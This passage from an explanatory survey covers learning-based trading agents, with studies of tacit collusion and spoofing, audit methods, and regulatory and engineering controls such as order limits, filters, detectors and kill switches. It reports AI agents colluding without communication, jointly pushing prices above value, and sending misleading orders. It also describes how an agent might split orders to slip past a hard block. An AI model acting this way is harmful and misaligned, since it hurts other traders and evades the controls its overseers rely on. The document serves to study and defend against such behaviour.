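| 3 and 3 | 6 ticks | 18 | 18 |
| 4 and 3 | 7 ticks | 20 | 15 |

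If both traders buy four lots, neither can gain by changing its order alone, so this competitive outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Both earn more if they each buy three, but then either can earn two more by cheating. The lower orders can last if each trader responds to cheating by buying four lots from then on, because the cheater gains two once and then earns two less in every later round.

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) replaced such traders with Q-learning agents in a simulated market. The market also contained a market maker, traders who bought and sold at random, and long-term investors who did not respond to information. The agents could not communicate, but their profits often rose above the competitive level.

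Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes two causes of collusion among trading agents. With little random trading, the agents learned that an aggressive order could push the price past a threshold and set off aggressive trading by the others. With a lot of random trading, bad luck made some aggressive orders look worse than they were, and the agents stopped trying them. The researchers call this "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of random trading, the agents did not reach a collusive outcome. Both causes made the market less liquid and its prices less informative.

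In a follow-up study, the same researchers gave the agents some ability to plan. Goldstein reports that these agents jointly pushed the price above the asset's value and then let it fall back, at the expense of traders who followed the trend.

### Objections and replies

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement and wrongdoing requires intent. Goldstein answers that regulators have required evidence of communication or intent because people find it hard to collude without them, whereas algorithms apparently do not. The disagreement is partly about what to call the behavior, which harms other traders equally either way, but its cause matters for fixing the problem.

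Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They ran two copies of a market with the same random draws, forced one agent to trade more aggressively for one period in one copy, and compared its rival's behaviour between the two copies.

Their Q-learning traders had closed 86% of the gap between competitive trading and a perfect cartel. Yet when one trader cheated, its rival never reacted, and the cheater's profit rose by 23% of a normal period's competitive profit. Agents trained to consider only the current period held back even more, although they could not have learned to avoid later punishment. The cause was the learning error that Dou and colleagues had described. A method that also learns from actions not taken removed it. With much less random trading, the rival reacted weakly, but cheating was still profitable. This does not match the punishment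 that Dou and colleagues found in quiet markets, though the two set-ups may not be comparable.

The test can detect punishment. In a game where two sellers set prices, Q-learning agents responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the original cut lost money.

Another objection is that training takes too long. When Cartea and colleagues let two market makers learn together, the chance of a random action took about 460,000 decisions to fall to 1%. At one decision every five seconds, that is about 98 trading days of costly experiments. The researchers reply that firms would do most of the training offline. Two of their market makers, trained separately offline, still manipulated more often together than alone when both started with no inventory, because each took advantage of the other's misleading orders. They manipulated less when they started with equal inventories.

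Most of these experiments also use copies of one algorithm, while real competitors' algorithms differ. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that agents trained on similar data, or built on the same model, may still share their errors. That would make "artificial stupidity" more plausible in real markets, but the paper does not measure this effect.

Simulated behaviour may not carry over to real markets, because the rule a Q-learning agent learns depends on the market it trains in, and researchers wrote the behaviour of the simulated market maker and investors. Goldstein dismisses this concern on the grounds that AI agents do not know the difference between simulated and real markets. An agent may follow the same rule in both, but it might have learned a different rule if it had trained in a real market.

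### Market makers that competed

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* found no evidence of collusion. Its first market maker, A, learned alone in a market that an adversary disturbed. A second, B1, then learned to maximize its own profit while trading against A, and a third, B2, learned to minimize A's profit. The table shows the results when the trained agents traded in a fixed market. The spread is the average of the agents' own spreads.

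| Agents in the market | Average spread | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 4.96 | 506 |
| B1 alone | 4.19 | 437 |
| A and B1 | 4.62 | 193 and 275 |
| B1 and a copy of itself | 4.24 | 219 and 223 |
| A and B2 | 4.01 | 81 and 261 |

A and B1 quoted different prices, held different inventories and seldom traded at the same moment. The study suggests that they did not collude because the market price moved independently of their orders, so they could not manipulate it. But they could still have colluded the way market makers normally would, by keeping their spreads wide.

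The design gave collusion little chance to develop. Each B agent learned against a finished version of A, so no two market makers learned together. They also could not observe each other's prices. When B1 joined A, the average spread fell only because B1 quoted a narrower spread, while A's own spread stayed almost the same.

The pair of B1 copies shows that profit and spreads are not enough to identify collusion. The copies followed the same fixed policy and shared the customers. Together they earned as much as B1 alone, and their spread was no narrower, so an auditor could mistake them for a cartel.

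### What an auditor can test

A high cancellation rate is normal, so it does not by itself show manipulation. In García Arenas's data, when Apple's queues were roughly balanced, 7.0 new buy orders arrived per second and traders cancelled 6.0. An auditor has to look at the sequence of events, such as whether the agent's cancellations cluster just after it trades on the other side of the book. Public data do not show which orders came from the same trader, but a firm that audits its own agent knows which orders the agent placed.

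Byrd's detector used only the type and direction of each action. On about 520,000 test sequences, it raised 36 false alarms and missed one case of spoofing. The spoofing examples in the test all came from variants of the hand-written spoofer that also supplied the training data, so the detector could do much worse on a method that a learning agent invents.

The auditor can also remove the supposed benefit of deception. *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated 12 traders who learned from the order book and 12 who ignored it. If an auditor replaced the first group with more of the second, misleading orders would have nobody to mislead. An agent that has finished training might still send them, so the auditor should compare its profit as well as its orders. If its profit falls from 100 to 20 while an honest market maker's falls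 from 60 to 55, the larger fall suggests that the agent depended on other traders' reactions to its orders. As a second check, the auditor can retrain the agent in the altered market. If the suspicious cancellations then disappear, the agent probably learned them because it benefited from misleading others.

To test for collusion, the auditor can force one agent to compete harder, as Tran and Yu did, and measure whether its rivals punish it and whether competing harder raises its profit. They also ran agents alone as a control. One small language model, trained by trading against copies of itself, earned as much as a cartel member would. It traded the same way when alone, so its restraint did not depend on having a rival.

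Auditors can also test agents against unfamiliar opponents, because an arrangement that agents learned together may collapse when one of them is replaced. In the market-making study, another agent learned to balance its own profit against harming A. It won 67% of the trades against A, but only 53% against B1, which it had never faced. An auditor who tested it only against A would have overestimated its advantage.

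### Why a clean result may not carry over

Gu and colleagues varied liquidity, or how easily traders could buy and sell, in nine simulated markets. Spoofing was much less profitable in the liquid markets, where the spoofers behaved more like ordinary traders. An agent could therefore pass an audit in a liquid market and then learn to manipulate if it kept training in an illiquid one. An audit for collusion has the same weakness. In Dou and colleagues' experiments, a test at an intermediate level of random trading would have missed the collusion that occurred at lower and higher levels.

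Some simulators cannot reveal whether an agent would learn to manipulate a real market. In a replay of recorded data, for example, nobody reacts to a misleading order, so the agent has no reason to learn deception. A simulated market that does react may react unrealistically. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which tests controls on trading agents along matched market paths, fits its price response to Nasdaq data but has no independent labels showing which behaviour was manipulation.

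An auditor can at least check that the simulated market can reward the forbidden conduct. Before training any agent, Byrd confirmed that his hand-written spoofer earned more than an honest version of the same program. If a known manipulator earns nothing extra in a simulator, an agent's good behaviour there is no evidence of how it would behave where manipulation is profitable.

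## Approval before trading and limits while trading

Neither a proof nor a clean audit in a simulator covers everything an agent might do in a live market. Regulators therefore require firms to control their trading algorithms before and during live trading. Most of these rules do not mention machine learning, but they apply to learned policies too.

### What the rules require

In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU)* (2016), numbered 2017/589 and usually called RTS 6, covers investment firms that trade by algorithm. The UK kept these rules after it left the EU. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, uses the same wording on testing and approval in its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017).

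U.S. brokers with direct access to exchanges must follow the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is for large U.S. banks. Three bank regulators issued it in April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011.

| | RTS 6 (EU and UK) | Market access rule (U.S.) | Bank guidance (U.S.) |
|---|---|---|---|
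| Testing | Before first use and before each substantial update | Regular review of the broker's controls | Validation, usually before first use |
| Stress volumes | Twice the highest message count and trading volume of the past six months | No figure | No figure |
| Changes | Review beforehand, and a record of who made and approved each one | No procedure for algorithms | Further validation, depending on the change |
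| Explanation | Compliance staff need a general understanding | No requirement | Interpretability measures are one option |
| Shutdown | Immediate cancellation of all waiting orders, and an orderly shutdown | No kill switch specified | No kill switch specified |
| Learned policies | No mention | No mention | Covers AI that is neither generative nor "agentic" |

The SEC's market access rule applies at the point where orders leave the broker. The broker's controls must reject orders that would exceed credit or capital limits, or whose price or size looks like an error. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks. In *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the private body that oversees U.S. brokers, lists common failings, such as exempting some types of order from price checks. FINRA also asks whether firms test their controls before the chief executive certifies them each year.

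The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, addressed AI in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (February 2026). The briefing is not binding, but it tells national regulators what to look for. It suggests that firms consider new tests after retraining a machine-learning component, and it warns that many small recalibrations could add up to a large, untested change. If nightly retraining made an agent's market orders 1% larger each time, they would be about 82% larger after 60 nights.

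ESMA also concludes that algorithms should be explainable, because compliance staff need a general understanding of how they work. But the briefing does not say how a firm should check that an explanation is accurate. It names reinforcement learning once, among the technologies that generate signals for conventional trading algorithms. It also asks firms to consider the risks when they set limits on orders. The EU's AI Act does not currently list trading by AI as a high-risk use, though the list is reviewed each year.

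The U.S. bank guidance does not make clear whether it covers learned trading agents. It excludes "agentic" AI without defining the term, which might include an agent that sends its own orders. It also defines a model as something that produces quantitative estimates, whereas a policy produces orders. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and banks face no penalty merely for departing from it. According to KPMG (2026), the regulators plan to ask for information about AI models.

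### What a firm learns from the required tests

RTS 6 requires conformance tests, which check that an algorithm handles an exchange's data correctly and interacts with its matching system as intended. The annual stress test checks that a firm's systems can handle twice as many messages as they did on their busiest day in the past six months. An agent could pass both tests while sending foolish orders, provided it sent them in the right format and on time. If the past six months were calm, the stress test may also use a volume well below that of a crash.

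RTS 6 also requires a firm's testing methods to ensure that an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and keeps working effectively in stressed markets. But it lists no market scenarios for testing this and sets no pass mark. Because of the oracle problem, developers also may not recognize unintended behaviour in an unfamiliar market.

Firms approach this requirement in very different ways. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. Some tested their algorithms on past periods of market stress, some on invented scenarios, and some on both. The better firms quickly added new crises to their test data, while others used simple simulations or considered too few scenarios. Some firms looked for misconduct mainly after trading. All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, though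 it is easier to check that an order is below a limit such as 500 shares than to check that it is sensible.

### Paper trading and small orders

After simulator tests and before full-scale trading, a firm can try paper trading, which means running the agent on live data and recording its orders without sending them. This can reveal a broken data feed or strange orders in current market conditions. But because the orders never reach the market, the firm has to guess which limit orders would have filled and how other traders would have reacted.

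The next step is to send real orders in small sizes. RTS 6 requires that, before deployment, firms set limits on the number of instruments and exchanges, the price, value and number of orders, and the size of positions. The FCA found that firms introduced algorithms slowly, and that some sent small pilot trades and examined them closely. Many firms gave an established algorithm a full new review before using it in another market.

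A firm learns little about market impact from small orders. Under the square-root law, if an order for 10,000 shares moves the price by 10 basis points, an order for 100 shares moves it by 1 basis point. Suppose random price changes give each measurement a standard deviation of 30 basis points. To measure the impact with a standard error of half its size, the firm would need about 36 of the large orders but 3,600 of the small ones.

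A pilot also tests the agent only in the market conditions that occur during it. If very wide spreads occur on one trading day in 250, independently of other days, a 22-day pilot has a 92% chance of missing them. The firm therefore still needs safeguards that work the first time the agent trades on such a day.

One way to arrange these safeguards is:

1. A detector compares the state with the training data and hands control to a simpler strategy if the state is too unfamiliar.
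2. Otherwise, the policy proposes an order.
3. A filter replaces the order if it breaks a rule.
4. Fixed limits block the order if its price, its size or the total position is too large.
5. A monitor watches the results, and a person or program can stop all trading.

### Limits on orders and positions

RTS 6 requires limits on the price, value and size of orders and on the number of messages a firm sends. After a strategy has run a set number of times, the system must also disable it until a staff member turns it back on.

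ESMA distinguishes hard blocks, which traders cannot override, from soft blocks, which warn traders but let them continue. A firm might set a soft block at 80 shares per order and a hard block at 100. ESMA warns that traders should not be able to get around a hard block by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. A learning agent trained with only this limit might learn to do the same, replacing a blocked order for 150 shares with two orders for 75, which would both pass.

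ESMA therefore expects firms to limit the parent order, each child order and the running total of child orders. For an agent with 1,000 shares to buy, the check on the total could be

*F* + *W* + *q* ≤ 1,000

where *F* is the number of shares already bought according to the exchange, *W* is the number in waiting orders and *q* is the size of the new order. If the agent has bought 700 shares and has 200 in waiting orders, it can order at most 100 more.

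Knight Capital had no such check in 2012, when an old function in its non-learning router kept sending unwanted orders. According to the SEC's 2013 order, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of the router's eight servers, and nobody else reviewed the installation. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The account where the unwanted shares built up had a $2 million position limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders.

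Limits of this kind would have stopped most of Knight's orders, but they cannot stop a bad order that is small enough. An agent could buy 50 shares at a poor price every ten seconds and never exceed the limits. The limits also need regular adjustment. A limit of 100 shares may be reasonable when 2,000 shares are on offer but too high when there are only 150. ESMA recommends that, where feasible, firms measure the impact of their orders during the day and update the limits.

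### A filter that replaces forbidden orders

A filter changes an order instead of just blocking it. For example, a few lines of ordinary code can enforce the buying agent's spread rule:

- If the spread is above ten ticks and at least 30 seconds remain, replace any market order with a limit order of the same size at the best bid.
- Otherwise, send the order unchanged.

If the code and its inputs are correct, the agent cannot break the rule, whatever its network outputs, so the firm doesn't need a formal proof about the network to enforce this rule.

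But the filter can push the agent into states it never encountered in training. Suppose the spread stays at 12 ticks and the agent keeps proposing market orders. The filter turns them all into limit orders, most of which never fill. With 20 seconds left, the rule no longer applies, and the agent still has 800 shares to buy in its last two decisions. If about 1,000 shares normally trade per minute, that is more than twice the usual volume for 20 seconds. Every order obeys the spread rule, but the agent must now rush to buy shares that it would have bought gradually, though expensively, without the filter.

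Developers can reduce this danger by training the agent with the filter on. They can also use a filter that keeps the agent in states from which it can still finish safely. For example, it might require the agent to have no more than 300 shares left when two minutes remain. But to choose that limit, developers need a model of how many shares will be for sale.

Marzari and colleagues describe such filters for other kinds of agent. The filter relies on a mathematical certificate that identifies safe states. If developers have to learn the certificate from data, they also have to verify it, which shifts the verification problem to the certificate. Shields, one family of filters, can guarantee safety while an agent runs, but researchers have so far demonstrated them mainly on small tasks with a limited number of states and actions.

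### A detector for unfamiliar states

A detector compares each state with the training data. To catch unfamiliar combinations of familiar values, it can use the Mahalanobis distance, a common measure that takes the relationships between inputs into account. For two inputs it is

*D*² = (*x*² − 2ρ*xy* + *y*²) / (1 − ρ²)

where *x* and *y* are the inputs' distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is their correlation. Suppose the quantity left and the time left had a correlation of 0.9 in training. If both are 1.4 standard deviations above average, as they might be early in an order, *D* is about 1.4. If the quantity is 1.4 above average but the time is 1.4 below, *D* is about 6.3. With an alarm threshold of 4, the detector would flag only the second state.

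The threshold also determines the number of false alarms. A broker with 2,000 orders a day and 60 decisions per order makes 120,000 decisions a day. Suppose that 12 of these involve an unfamiliar state. The table shows three thresholds, with invented detection rates.

| False-alarm rate per decision | False alarms per day | Unfamiliar states detected | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
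| 1% | 1,200 | 11.9 of 12 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 120 | 10.8 of 12 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 12 | 7.2 of 12 | 38% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, more than nine in ten alarms are false. Staff who have to investigate every alarm may stop paying attention. Before the market opened on the day of Knight's loss, its systems sent staff 97 automated emails about an error in the router. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

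The broker could wait for three alarms in a row before acting. Mistaken interventions would be extremely rare if false alarms were independent, but states ten seconds apart are usually similar, so one false alarm makes the next more likely. Waiting would also let the agent send two more orders before the broker acted on a real problem.

Such a detector can miss a new regime if each observation looks ordinary, as in Moret and Lillo's shifting market. An unfamiliar state can also be harmless, as many of the new stocks were for Tran and Yu's policy. Firms can therefore monitor results as well, for example by comparing actual trading costs with expected ones. This can reveal a new regime the detector misses, but only after the agent has started to lose money.

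Firms can predict when some unusual market conditions will occur. *Nine Challenges in Modern Algorithmic Trading and Controls* (Shen, 2021) lists days with shortened trading hours, central-bank announcements or changes to a stock index as times when trading patterns can differ from normal. A firm can plan for these days instead of waiting for an alarm.

### A simpler strategy to fall back on

When the detector raises an alarm, a fallback strategy has to take over the unfinished order. A common, simple one is to trade equal amounts at regular intervals. If the agent has 600 shares left to buy and five minutes to go, the fallback buys 20 shares every ten seconds. Shen suggests such schedules for thinly traded stocks, because waiting leaves more to buy later and may raise the cost.

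The fallback also makes false alarms more expensive. If each decision independently has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5.8% of orders will have at least one. If the fallback costs two ticks more per share than the agent, these alarms raise the average cost by at most 0.12 ticks per share. A false-alarm rate of 1% would affect about 45% of orders and could raise the average cost by up to 0.9 ticks per share.

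A simple fallback strategy is easier to predict but may be no safer. The algorithm that sold E-Mini futures in May 2010 was simple, but it sold regardless of price. A fallback therefore needs price limits. Developers also have to test it from the states in which it might take over. For example, if it takes over with 600 shares left to buy and 20 seconds remaining, splitting the order into two equal slices means buying 300 shares at a time.

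If the detector's measure hovers around the threshold, control may switch repeatedly between the agent and the fallback, with each cancelling the other's orders. The firm can avoid this by leaving the fallback in control until the order is complete or a person restores the agent.

### When stopping causes losses

RTS 6 requires a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders on every exchange. The firm must also know which algorithm sent each order, so it can stop one agent without stopping the rest. Its monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

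Knight's router traded an average of roughly 147,000 shares a second. At that rate, it would have traded about 735,000 shares in the five seconds before the alert. For a fast agent, limits applied before each order leaves the firm are therefore more important than any alarm.

Staff also need to know in advance what to switch off. While the router was still trading, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This made the problem worse by activating the old function on those servers too.

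Cancelling the waiting orders does not undo completed trades. Suppose a firm buys 10,000 shares and its agent begins selling an equal amount of a related contract to offset the risk. If someone stops the agent after it has sold 4,000, 6,000 shares are unprotected, and a $2 fall in the share price would cost the firm $12,000. For a hedging agent, the safest response may be to stop opening new positions but finish the hedge by a simpler method. RTS 6 requires firms to plan how to manage their remaining orders and positions after a shutdown, and to test those plans every year.

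Stopping can also harm the rest of the market. The FCA describes algorithmic trading firms as a major source of liquidity in many of the most active markets. Suppose ten market makers supply most of the waiting orders in a stock, and each has a 5% chance of stopping on a given day. The chance that all ten stop is about one in ten trillion if they stop independently, but 5% if their detectors are so similar that the same events trigger all of them. Anyone who needed to sell would then find hardly any buyers, even though each firm had protected itself.

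Exchanges can respond with circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large price move. A pause gives market makers time to check their systems and return. But it also stops other firms from trading on that exchange, including any with a half-completed hedge.
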